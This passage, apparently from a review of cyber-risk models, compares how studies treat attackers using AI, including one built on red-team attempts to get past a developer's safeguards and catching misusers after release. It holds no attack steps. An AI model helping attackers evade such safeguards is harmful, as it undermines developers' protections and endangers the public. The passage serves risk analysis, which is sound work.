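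Landolt and colleagues varied the rates to see whether early access for defenders remained the best policy. In the one-flaw version, it remained best in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on which pair of models they compared. They based the variation on disagreement among the five panellists, which were all the same model with different instructions and might share its mistakes. They also drew each rate independently, so they rarely tested what happens if the panel's estimates are too optimistic for every defensive step at once.

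### An attacker who buys AI

None of the three models lets the attacker decide how much to spend on AI, but *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a theoretical paper, does. In its model, the defender and attacker each choose how much to invest, and the attacker may also have to pay a fixed cost to start using AI. The attacker's AI makes breaches more likely in general and also makes the defender's AI less effective. This second effect grows with the defender's investment, so defensive spending can give the attacker a reason to invest.

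For example, suppose a breach is worth 100 to an attacker and AI costs the attacker 10.

| | Chance of a breach if the attacker has no AI | Chance if the attacker has AI | Value of AI to the attacker | Does the attacker buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender has no AI | 0.20 | 0.25 | 5 | No |
| Defender has AI | 0.08 | 0.20 | 12 | Yes |

With these invented figures, a fixed model would predict that the defender's AI cuts the chance of a breach from 0.20 to 0.08. Once the attacker responds by buying AI, the chance is still 0.20. The defender has only made the attack more expensive, which might discourage poorer attackers. If the price of AI were higher, this attacker would not buy it and the defence would work as planned.

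### Data and checks against events

The models with more freedom for the attacker do not simply need more data. They need data of a different kind.

| Model | What the attacker may change | Data it needs | Check against events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Nothing within an attack; AI changes the price of each stage | Past attacks, cost estimates, AI test results | Real incidents shaped the basket, but nobody tested whether cheaper stages led to more attacks |
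| Clymer and colleagues | The red team's approach to the safeguards | Red-team results, attempts per year, persistence, damage | None; the developer is imaginary |
| Landolt and colleagues | Which flaw to work on, which route to take, when to attack | Weekly success rates, installation times, cost of delay | One company chose a similar policy, but there is no comparison of attack rates |

For the third model, the authors cite Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. Mozilla reportedly used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. This supports the assumption that defenders can make good use of a head start. Testing the prediction about attackers would require comparing attacks on software whose makers had early access with attacks on similar software whose makers did not. The authors say they have not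 validated their timings against any specific rollout.

Cyberattacks are common enough to make such a comparison possible. The safety case deals with large-scale harm, and there may be no past cases from which to estimate the number of attempts or the damage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls the company's harm estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios "highly uncertain" for this reason, and the company uses them to prioritize scenarios. A developer could still check one part of the uplift model after release by comparing the time its red team needed with the time taken by the misusers it catches, though the ones it catches may be the least skilled.
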